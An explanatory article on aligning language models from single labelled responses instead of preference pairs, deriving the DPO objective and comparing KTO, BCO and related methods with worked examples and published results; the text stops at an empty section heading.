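# Aligning language models without paired responses

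## Why preference training usually compares two responses

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, when the model can already write fluent text and developers adjust it to give answers that people judge to be better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and preference training shifts probability from responses people dislike to ones they like. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

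Most preference training uses paired data, in which each record holds a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which is better. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a survey that also covers language models, calls this the most common form of feedback. Other methods learn from one response at a time, each with its own label or score, such as the thumbs-up a user gives a chatbot's answer. These records are easier to collect but harder to learn from, partly because people are poor at giving absolute scores, but mainly because the mathematics of the training objective includes a constant that a second response removes.

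### From judgements to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up learning from comparisons to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices by scoring the clips, and the system then learned behaviour that scored well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Labellers chose the best of four continuations written by a version of the language model GPT-2. About 5,000 choices were enough to make the model's prose more vividly descriptive, and people preferred the new text to the old 86% of the time.

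OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes what became the standard form of the procedure. Contractors first write example answers, which the language model learns to imitate. They then rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they ranked higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, but the reward model trained on every pair in each ranking, so a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons.

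A judgement that one response beats another is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

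The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two rewards gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

To train a reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 40 from every response to another would leave it unchanged. Comparisons therefore leave the zero point of the scale undetermined, separately for each prompt. Christiano and colleagues set a zero point by convention, rescaling their rewards to an average of zero. OpenAI also did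 so, shifting its reward model so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average.

### The objective and its solution

Simply maximising the reward would be a mistake, since the reward model is only an approximation and is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref. For each prompt they look for the policy π that maximises

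(average of r(x,y) over responses from π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), over responses from π. The log-ratio is positive for a response that π makes more likely than the reference policy does. A smaller penalty weight β allows larger changes from the reference policy. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid and preserves variety. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which they had not asked the labellers to judge.

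This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short enough to follow in full. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as follows. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses from π, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Maximising that is the same as minimising the average of

log(π/π_ref) − r/β = log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]

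The quantity π_ref · exp(r/β) is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing by its sum repairs that. The sum is the normaliser, or partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

and the repaired distribution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In these terms, the quantity to minimise is KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the reference policy, the rewards and β, so changing the policy affects only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

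Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the identity on which nearly everything about single-response training turns:

r(x,y) − V*(x) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where V*(x) = β log Z(x)

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write the solution in this form, with V* as a value function. V*(x) is also the highest score that the penalised objective can reach on prompt x. Training should make a response more likely if its reward is above V*(x) and less likely if its reward is below. The response's log-ratio should end up equal to the reward's signed distance from V*(x), divided by β.

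### Three responses worked through

Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | +0.97 |

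The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 2.79, and its logarithm is V* ≈ 1.03. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, and the difference is V*. Putting all the probability on C would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 from leaving the policy unchanged.

B's probability should fall slightly, even though its score of 1 is positive and above the reference policy's average of 0.70. A learner who saw only B might reasonably make it more likely, because B's score alone doesn't determine the right change, which also depends on the responses B competes with. Suppose B's text and score stay the same. If C had a reward of 0 instead of 2, V* would fall to 0.42 and B's optimal probability would rise to 0.54. If instead A had a reward of 2 rather than 0, V* would be 1.79 and B's optimal probability would drop to 0.14.

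The threshold also depends on β. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) notes that when V* is estimated from a group of sampled responses, the estimate approaches the group's best reward as β approaches zero, and the group's average reward as β grows very large. In the example these limits are 2 and 0.70. With β = 10 the threshold is 0.73, and B's probability rises slightly. With β = 0.1 the threshold is 1.84, and B's probability falls almost to zero. So even with a perfectly accurate score for a response, the learner also needs V* to determine whether to make that response more or less likely.

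### How a second response removes the constant

V* is the same for every response to a prompt. Writing the identity once for y₁ and once for y₂, and subtracting, eliminates it:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

For C and B, the left side is 2 − 1 = 1 and the right side is 0.97 − (−0.03) = 1, and neither calculation requires knowing Z.

The reward gap on the left is also exactly the quantity that the Bradley–Terry model turns into a probability of preference. Rafailov and colleagues put the right side in its place, replaced the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and asked for the policy under which the recorded judgements are most probable. The result is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

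−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat β times the log-ratio as the policy's implicit reward. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling of responses during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, and does so more strongly when the implicit rewards rank the two in the wrong order. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time in GPT-4's judgement, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

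A method can find the optimal policy without computing Z, a constant on which that policy depends, because probabilities must add up to one. If the data establish that B is worth 1 more than A, and C is worth 2 more than A, then the optimal probabilities of A, B and C must be in the proportions 0.50 to 0.82 to 1.48. Only one set of numbers in those proportions adds up to one, so normalising the policy sets the scale that Z would otherwise set.

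For this to work, the comparisons must connect all the responses that matter. Suppose the data contained only comparisons between A and B. One policy that fits them perfectly leaves the probability of C at 0.20 and raises that of B to 0.50, although B should be at 0.29. Countless other policies fit equally well, including some that lower the probability of both A and B. Comparing two responses removes the constant from the loss without determining its value, which can matter when there is little data.

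### The case for pairs

In the three-response example, Z can be computed by hand. For a real model the sum runs over every text the model could write, and sampling may not help much, because rare responses with high rewards dominate the average. In the example, C has a fifth of the reference probability but contributes more than half of Z at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it contributes practically all of Z, so a sample that missed C would be useless. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z takes about 10^40 samples. They say that existing methods like DPO use two responses to eliminate this term. The 10^40 figure depends on the long upper tail of the normal distribution. Where a reward can only be 0 or 1, as when a program checks an answer to a mathematics problem,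 estimating Z is far easier, provided the reference policy sometimes gets the answer right.

Pairs also hold the prompt fixed. A decent answer to a hard question may deserve a lower score than a lazy answer to an easy one, so pooling single scores across prompts can make a difference in difficulty look like a difference in response quality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward of every response changes neither the preferences that Bradley–Terry predicts nor the optimal policy. The policy stays the same because the shift also raises V*(x) by f(x), and the two cancel. Comparisons similarly remove the effect of a rater's strictness or generosity, as long as the same rater judges both responses.

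The remaining argument is that people can find comparing easier than scoring. Ziegler and colleagues report that labellers in early experiments found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning. One could object that scores must carry at least as much information as comparisons, since anyone can sort scores into an order. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested that objection in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors,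 or disagreements in the two tasks that had no correct answer.

Direct comparison was more accurate and faster on all seven tasks. Its error rate was 17% for distances between cities, against 46% for the converted scores, and 6% for the areas of circles, against 18%. The median person took 144 seconds to compare paragraphs by their number of spelling mistakes, and 525 seconds to count the mistakes. People evidently do not compare two things by scoring each one mentally and subtracting. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) later argued that the objection wrongly assumes scores and comparisons suffer from the same kind of noise.

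AI raters seem to have a related difficulty. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a language model rated exchanges from 0 to 10. The researchers had to define the scale relative to the whole population of replies and instruct the model to avoid middling scores, because otherwise its ratings clustered between 5 and 7. Comparisons required no scale, but they took 32,000 calls to the model, while ratings took 2,400. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) goes further and treats a stable comparison as information in its own right, with no underlying absolute score.

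The evidence about people has limits. Most of the tasks that Shah and colleagues used have little in common with judging a chatbot. The nearest is probably rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, where comparisons had the smallest advantage in accuracy of the seven tasks, with an error rate of 29% against 31%. A comparison also yields a single bit, whereas a score can take many values. In their theoretical analysis, the error of both methods shrinks at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so comparisons are better only where their noise is low enough, which is not always the case. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ziegler and his co-authors agreed among themselves on only about 60% of choices among four texts, where guessing would give 25%. Finally, Shah and colleagues tested numerical answers, so their results do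 not show that people are bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which asks for much less than a number between 0 and 100.

The argument about the constant is therefore the strongest of these, since it holds no matter how well people can score responses. However, Richemond and colleagues point out that user logs hardly ever contain two answers to the same prompt, that developers generally pay raters to compare responses while users could leave simple ratings at a much larger scale, and that telling two responses apart gets harder as both improve. Matrenok and colleagues add that a comparison doesn't record how good either response is in absolute terms. The label is the same whether both responses are better than what the model now writes or both are worse.

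### What "without pairs" can mean

Researchers use the phrase "without paired responses" for methods that leave out quite different things, and a method can avoid pairs in one sense while depending on them in another.

Some methods drop the comparison label but still use two responses. In reward distillation, the policy learns from the difference between the two responses' scores. No one has to say which response is better, and the randomness of individual preference judgements disappears. V* still cancels by the same subtraction as in DPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses both methods.

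Others drop the second response from the dataset. Richemond and colleagues work with records of one prompt, one response and one reward, where a thumbs-up might count as 1. *KTO* (2024) presents a method that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. In its experiments, the method did as well as preference-based methods or better. This sense of "without pairs" poses the hardest problem, because a method can't cancel V* by subtracting one response from another within a record and has to deal with it in some other way.

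A further group of methods avoids sampling a second response during training. This matters for on-policy methods, which learn from responses the current policy has just generated. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt at every step, which takes time. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, sample just one. Before training, however, they sample eight responses to every prompt from the reference policy and use them to estimate V*. Their method therefore still needs several responses per prompt, but generates most of them at an earlier stage, where this can be done more efficiently. Standard DPO samples nothing during training but needs two responses in every record.

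Training that uses scores for single responses can also depend on pairs, if the reward model that produces the scores learned from them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system for chat characters in which a reward model learns from chosen and rejected responses, then scores single responses to guide reinforcement learning.

A method without paired responses needs another way to obtain V*(x) or a workable substitute. It can measure good-or-bad labels against a common reference point, or treat learning from them as a classification or inference problem. It can also learn each prompt's value alongside the policy, estimate that value from sampled responses, or transform the rewards so that the value is known in advance. Another option is to take the training signal from an existing reward model or a teacher model.

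## KTO: good-or-bad labels measured against a reference point

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) is the best-known method for learning from one labelled response at a time. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, argue that it is enough to label each response desirable or undesirable. They also dispute the goal of DPO, which is to find the policy under which people's recorded choices are most probable. They argue that a policy can do well at that without producing the responses people value most. KTO is meant to maximise that value, or utility, directly.

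KTO does not calculate V*(x). It measures every response in a batch against one shared reference point, an idea that comes from behavioural economics.

### Gains, losses and human-aware losses

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory in the 1970s to describe how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they already have. They become less sensitive to changes farther from that point, so going from winning $100 to winning $200 feels like a bigger change than going from $1,100 to $1,200. They are also loss-averse, which means they feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to experimental choices in 1992, a gain of z dollars has a value of z^0.88 and a loss of z dollars has a value of −2.25 × z^0.88. Winning $100 then has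 a value of about 58, winning $200 about 106, and losing $100 about −129.

KTO applies this to text by using the log-ratio in place of money. The reference point is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. A response counts as a gain if training has raised its probability by more than that average. The logistic function σ replaces the power curve and keeps its diminishing sensitivity, because it is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions.

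Ethayarajh and colleagues call any loss with this structure a human-aware loss. It needs an implicit reward for the response, a reference point that averages the implicit rewards of some alternative responses, and a non-decreasing value function applied to the difference between them. They prove that DPO and the clipped objective of PPO both meet the definition. In DPO, the rejected response is the only alternative and log σ is the value function. They attribute part of both methods' advantage over simply imitating good responses to this shared structure. Under this definition, the implicit reward of DPO's rejected response is only one possible reference point, and KTO uses an average instead.

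### The loss

Write ρ(x,y) for the log-ratio and z₀ for the reference point. Each response has a margin m, which is positive when the policy already agrees with the label:

m = β(ρ(x,y) − z₀) for a desirable response

m = β(z₀ − ρ(x,y)) for an undesirable response

KTO minimises the average of

λ · (1 − σ(m))

where the weight λ is λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones.

Both λ_D and λ_U default to 1, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that weighting desirable responses slightly more generally works best, even though loss aversion would suggest making λ_U larger. If the data hold n_D desirable and n_U undesirable responses, they recommend keeping λ_D·n_D between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U·n_U. With one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would stay at 1 and λ_D would be between 10 and 15. They suspect that on most benchmarks, giving good answers matters more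 than avoiding bad ones, and suggest weighting undesirable responses more for a task such as preventing toxic output.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the human loss-aversion figure of 2.25. Setting λ_D to 0.5 and λ_U to 1, so that bad responses count twice as much as good ones, cut a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling λ_D instead cut it to 45.3. KTO therefore makes little use of loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory behind its name. It does use the theory's reference point and flattening curve.

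### Estimating the reference point

An exact z₀ would require fresh responses from the policy at every training step, which is slow. KTO estimates it from text already in the batch:

1. Take a batch of m prompts with their responses.
2. Shift the responses by one place, so that prompt 1 goes with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, and the last prompt with response 1.
3. Compute the log-ratio of each mismatched response, given the prompt it now follows.
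4. Average these log-ratios, and replace the average with zero if it is negative, since a KL divergence cannot be negative.
5. Use the result as z₀ for every response in the batch.

Suppose a batch has four mismatched log-ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2. Their average is 2, so z₀ = 2. With β = 0.1, a desirable response whose own log-ratio is 12 has a margin of 1 and a value of σ(1) = 0.73. An undesirable response with the same log-ratio has a margin of −1 and a value of 0.27.

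The estimate pairs prompts with mismatched responses because the correctly matched ones would be a poor sample. People often choose matched responses as clear examples of good or bad answers, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is still biased, but add that a person's sense of what is normal would also be biased, towards the responses that person had judged recently.

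The reference point keeps a policy from making much progress on desirable responses by favouring a certain style of text after any prompt, because the mismatched log-ratios would rise too and the margins would barely move. To increase the margins, the policy has to learn what makes a response suit its own prompt. This protection is weaker for undesirable responses because z₀ cannot fall below zero, so a policy can increase its margins on them by making all the text in the batch less likely.

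During each update, KTO treats z₀ as a fixed number and passes no gradient through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues give stability as the reason. A more basic reason is that if the gradient did flow through z₀, the policy could reduce its loss on a desirable response by making the mismatched text less likely, although nobody has judged that text as an answer to that prompt. With z₀ fixed, the label alone determines whether an update pushes a response's probability up or down, and the reference point affects only how strongly.

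The quality of the estimate depends on the batch. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source version, recommends processing at least four examples together and says that adding up many smaller batches does not fix a poor estimate. Developers can sometimes leave z₀ at zero, such as when the model has already learned to imitate the same desirable responses. In one experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues, doing so lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

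### Why extreme examples hardly move the policy

The strength of each push is proportional to the slope of the logistic function at the margin, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). DPO's margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of its two responses, and its loss has a different slope.

| Margin | Slope in KTO | Slope in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
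| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO both nearly ignore examples that the policy already gets right by a wide margin. KTO also nearly ignores examples that the policy gets badly wrong, while DPO pushes hard on them. At a margin of −5, DPO pushes about 150 times as hard as KTO. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means a log-ratio 50 away from the reference point. Modest changes per token can produce this gap in a long response, because log-ratios add up over the tokens, or word pieces. Starting from z₀ = 0, a 200-token response gets there if each token becomes about 28% more likely on average.

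Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this a strength when labels are noisy. If the policy has moved far from a response that someone labeled desirable, the label may be a mistake, and KTO will not change the policy to fit it. They concede that a correct label on a difficult example produces the same large negative margin, so KTO may neglect the examples the policy could learn most from. To counter this, they suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data.

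How serious the objection is depends on how examples reach such margins. At the start of training, all log-ratios are normally zero, so the loss has its maximum slope, 0.25, for every example. An example reaches a margin of −5 only after updates from other examples have moved the policy against its label. KTO therefore gives less weight to labels that conflict with the rest of the data. These include both mistakes and legitimate exceptions to a rule, and the loss cannot distinguish between them.

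The best evidence for the flattening curve comes from an experiment that changed only the curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. KTO scored 53.5 on GSM8K and 52.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, against 40.0 and 44.1 for DPO. When they replaced σ with log σ, which has DPO's slopes, KTO's scores fell to 42.5 and 43.2. Since the labels and the reference point had not changed, most of KTO's lead on those two tests evidently came from how it treats badly wrong examples. Replacing the curve with a straight line lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score further, to 6.1.

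Their other argument about noise concerns raters who contradict one another. Suppose a share p of them, more than half, prefer response a to response b, and the rest prefer b. The best policy for DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of a against b by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With p = 0.6 and β = 1, the factor is 1.5. If the reference policy gave b twice the probability of a, the trained policy would still give b, the minority's choice, a higher probability than a. Every KTO update with equal weights raises the probability of a relative to b.

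This comparison unfairly favours KTO because it sets DPO's endpoint against the direction of KTO's updates. Starting from the reference policy, DPO's updates also make a more likely relative to b. They stop at a factor of 1.5 because the KL penalty balances the raters' weak majority against the reference policy, as the objective requires. At the more usual β of 0.1, the factor is 58 and the problem rarely arises. KTO's updates keep favouring a, though more and more weakly, so even a 51–49 split would in principle lead towards always giving the majority's answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves note that many theories of fairness would reject this way of settling disagreements.

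### The comparison with DPO

The main experiments, from 2024, used two families of open models, Pythia and Llama, with about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The data combined three public collections of human preferences: Anthropic's HH, OpenAssistant, and SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit. Ethayarajh and colleagues created labels for KTO by splitting each pair and marking the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's responses against the dataset's target responses.

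After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO had the higher win rate on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The difference was not significant on the Pythia models. On the two larger Llama models, KTO alone performed about as well as KTO after supervised fine-tuning. DPO alone produced rambling responses that sometimes included invented turns of conversation.

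Another experiment used Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the OpenAssistant data. Both people and GPT-4 judged the model's outputs against the dataset's responses.

| Judge | KTO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.2% | 60.0% |
| People (214 comparisons per method) | 72.9% | 62.1% |

The difference was statistically significant only among human judges. People and GPT-4 agreed on about two-thirds of individual comparisons, so the automatic win rates in this literature are a rough guide at best.

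On UltraFeedback, KTO averaged 39.9 over six benchmarks, against 36.1 for DPO. But KTO was barely ahead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and did worse on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, where it scored 31.2 against DPO's 36.5.

KTO still beat DPO when it saw only one response per prompt, so its advantage did not depend on labels that came from pairs. Those labels had given it both a good and a bad response to each prompt, though not side by side. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, probably put KTO at a disadvantage. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default for every method, although they found that KTO usually does best with a rate 2 to 10 times higher.

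### Newer models

Learning rates also complicate later comparisons. *KTO* recommends starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, but Hugging Face suggests a ceiling of 10⁻⁶ for most models at β = 0.1, and advises against going outside the range from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ in general. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) uses 5 × 10⁻⁸ for both DPO and KTO. It trains until the loss converges, which should reduce any disadvantage from the low rate, but a rate a hundred times below the one *KTO* recommends is a doubtful basis for ranking KTO against DPO.

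The mix of labels is another complication. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) applies DPO, KTO and ORPO to classifying text about mental health. It tests rebalanced data in separate experiments because such methods can be highly sensitive to class proportions. Without this separation, an improvement from better class balance could be mistaken for the effect of a better loss.

The current version of *KTO* adds recommended settings and results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but no DPO runs for comparison. The results qualify the finding that KTO can skip the imitation stage. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 skipped it, the score on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat quality, rose from 13.0 to 16.6, but the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 32.4 to 20.4. The two runs also used different values of β, so skipping the stage may not be the only cause of these changes. The original claim was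 limited to larger models.

DPO and KTO are normally offline methods, and methods that learn from the policy's fresh responses generally perform better. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), the last two of whom helped invent KTO, explain this in *Humanline* with another part of prospect theory, its account of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that fresh responses better match what people perceive the model as likely to produce. They built this misjudgment of probabilities into DPO, KTO and GRPO, and the modified versions matched their online counterparts while learning from offline data and running up to six times faster. If that holds up, the choice between KTO and DPO may matter less than how well the training data match what people expect from the current policy.

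### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked response and fills in many positions at once over several steps. It can produce the same text in a vast number of ways, so it is infeasible to compute the exact probability and therefore the log-ratio.

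*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models. The method hides a random part of the response, measures how well the model predicts the hidden tokens, and averages over four or eight random maskings. This average estimates the ELBO, a lower bound on the response's log-probability. The policy's ELBO minus the reference policy's ELBO replaces the log-ratio in KTO. This introduces some bias, since the difference between two lower bounds need not equal the difference between the true values. The method uses the same random masks for both models to reduce noise.

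They also changed the reference point to the average over the batch's own responses, without mismatching prompts and responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided this kind of sample as unrepresentative, but it worked and needs no extra computation. Removing the reference point lowered the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points in three settings.

The baseline was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the starting model for training. The trained models had win rates against it of 65.9% on the kto-mix-14k test set and 62.3% on the UltraFeedback-Binary test set, with ties split equally. GPT-4o mini judged each pair of responses in both orders. With a newer judge, GPT-4.1 mini, the win rates were 63.8% and 62.2%. The datasets' own preferred responses had win rates of 70.1% and 61.6% against the same baseline. Other abilities changed little. The GSM8K score rose from 79.5 to 82.8, and the score on HellaSwag,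 a test of common sense, fell from 78.0 to 77.3.

LLaDA-1.5, which learned from about 350,000 pairs through a version of DPO, reached only 57.2% and 60.3%. Jindal and colleagues caution that the comparison is not like for like, because their own models were trained on data from the same sources as the test prompts and LLaDA-1.5 was not. The experiment shows that KTO can improve a diffusion model. Testing whether good-or-bad labels work as well as pairs for such a model would require training a paired method on the same data.

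### The missing value for each prompt

Richemond and colleagues say that KTO's simplifications bias it towards suboptimal policies. KTO does not learn a value for each prompt, and they read it as assuming that the normaliser is the same for every prompt in a batch. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) repeats the criticism. Richemond and colleagues prove, for their own loss, that using the best single constant as the value would still recover the optimal policy if every prompt had the same value, but real prompts differ too much in difficulty for that condition to hold.

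The reference point z₀ estimates a KL divergence, not V*. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.32, while V* is 1.03. A better estimate of z₀ would not fix this, because z₀ never affects the direction of an update. In KTO, the labeller therefore has to make the comparison with V*. If a user gives a thumbs-up to every response with a reward above 0, training will push up the probability of B, which has a reward of 1 but should become slightly less likely. To label B correctly, the user would need a cutoff of 1.03 for this prompt and a different cutoff for the next.

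If every possible answer to an easy prompt deserves a thumbs-up and all the rewards are equal, V* equals that shared reward, and the best policy leaves every probability unchanged. KTO, however, raises the probability of whichever answers are in the data. If those answers came from the current policy, these increases would cancel out on average, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. When the answers come from users, paid writers or other models, the increases generally do not cancel, and the policy drifts towards answers typical of that source. Hugging Face's version of KTO includes an alternative loss without the KL term, for use when the desirable responses are better than what the model would normally write, which is close to the condition that V* expresses.

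Ethayarajh and colleagues can answer that they are pursuing a different objective. Suppose two answers to one prompt have rewards of −2 and −1, and two answers to another have rewards of 4 and 5. The second pair's rewards are both 6 higher, which changes neither the Bradley–Terry preferences nor the optimal policy. But people would be unhappy with both answers to the first prompt and pleased with both answers to the second. With a fixed reference point, the two pairs differ in utility even though their preference probabilities are the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger when humans judged the answers than when GPT-4 did.

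The reply justifies a different goal, but it does not fully answer the objection. A policy can't choose which prompts people send, only how to answer them, and such a shift does not change which answer to a given prompt is best. Utility could still matter for a model that cannot learn everything, by focusing training on prompts whose answers are near the line between bad and good. That would require the right utility function, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the one they borrowed, which describes gambles over money, almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

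The direct test supports the critics. DRO-V, the method of Richemond and colleagues, learns a value for each prompt, and an AI judge preferred its responses to KTO's 63% of the time with a smaller model and 58% with a larger one. However, their data had numerical rewards, so they created labels for KTO by marking a response desirable if its reward was above the average for its batch of 32 examples. A good answer to a hard prompt could therefore be labelled undesirable, so some of the gap may be due to the labels rather than KTO's loss.

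## BCO, PIPA and PMPO: labels as classification or inference

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), PIPA and PMPO learn from the same good-or-bad labels as KTO, but they use ordinary statistics instead of a theory of how people value outcomes. BCO trains the policy as a classifier that tells good responses from bad ones. PIPA and PMPO treat each label as evidence and use probability to infer which policy the evidence supports. All three methods must still handle a quantity that varies by prompt. PIPA learns it, while BCO and PMPO replace it with a constant.

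### BCO's bound on the DPO loss

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) starts from a classifier that gives a response with implicit reward r a probability σ(r) of being good. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is therefore −log σ(r_w) for a good response with implicit reward r_w, and −log σ(−r_l) for a bad response with implicit reward r_l.

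Suppose the two responses answer the same prompt. Since −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), their losses add up to

log[(1 + e^(−r_w))(1 + e^(r_l))] = log[1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)) + e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l)]

The DPO loss for this pair is log[1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l))]. The classifier's loss has two extra terms, both always positive, so it is always larger than the DPO loss. Minimizing the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, without requiring the two responses to be paired during training.

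The ceiling is more useful the closer it is. With implicit rewards of 2 and 1, the two extra terms come to e^(−2) + e^1, or about 2.85. Most of this comes from the bad response, which the classifier takes to be good because its reward is above 0. DPO looks only at the gap between the rewards, so it has no such problem. Jung and colleagues fix this by subtracting a shift δ from both rewards. The gap stays the same, so the bound still holds, and the error term becomes

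e^(−(r_w − δ)) + e^(r_l − δ)

The error term is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. At δ = 1.5 it is 1.21, and the classifier's loss falls from 1.44 to 0.95. That is still about three times the DPO loss of 0.31, so the loss BCO minimises is related to the DPO loss but not very close to it.

BCO can't find the midpoint for each prompt because each record has only one response. Instead, it uses a single δ, halfway between the average implicit rewards of the good and bad responses, and smooths it with a moving average over training.

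### Why the shift has to go below zero

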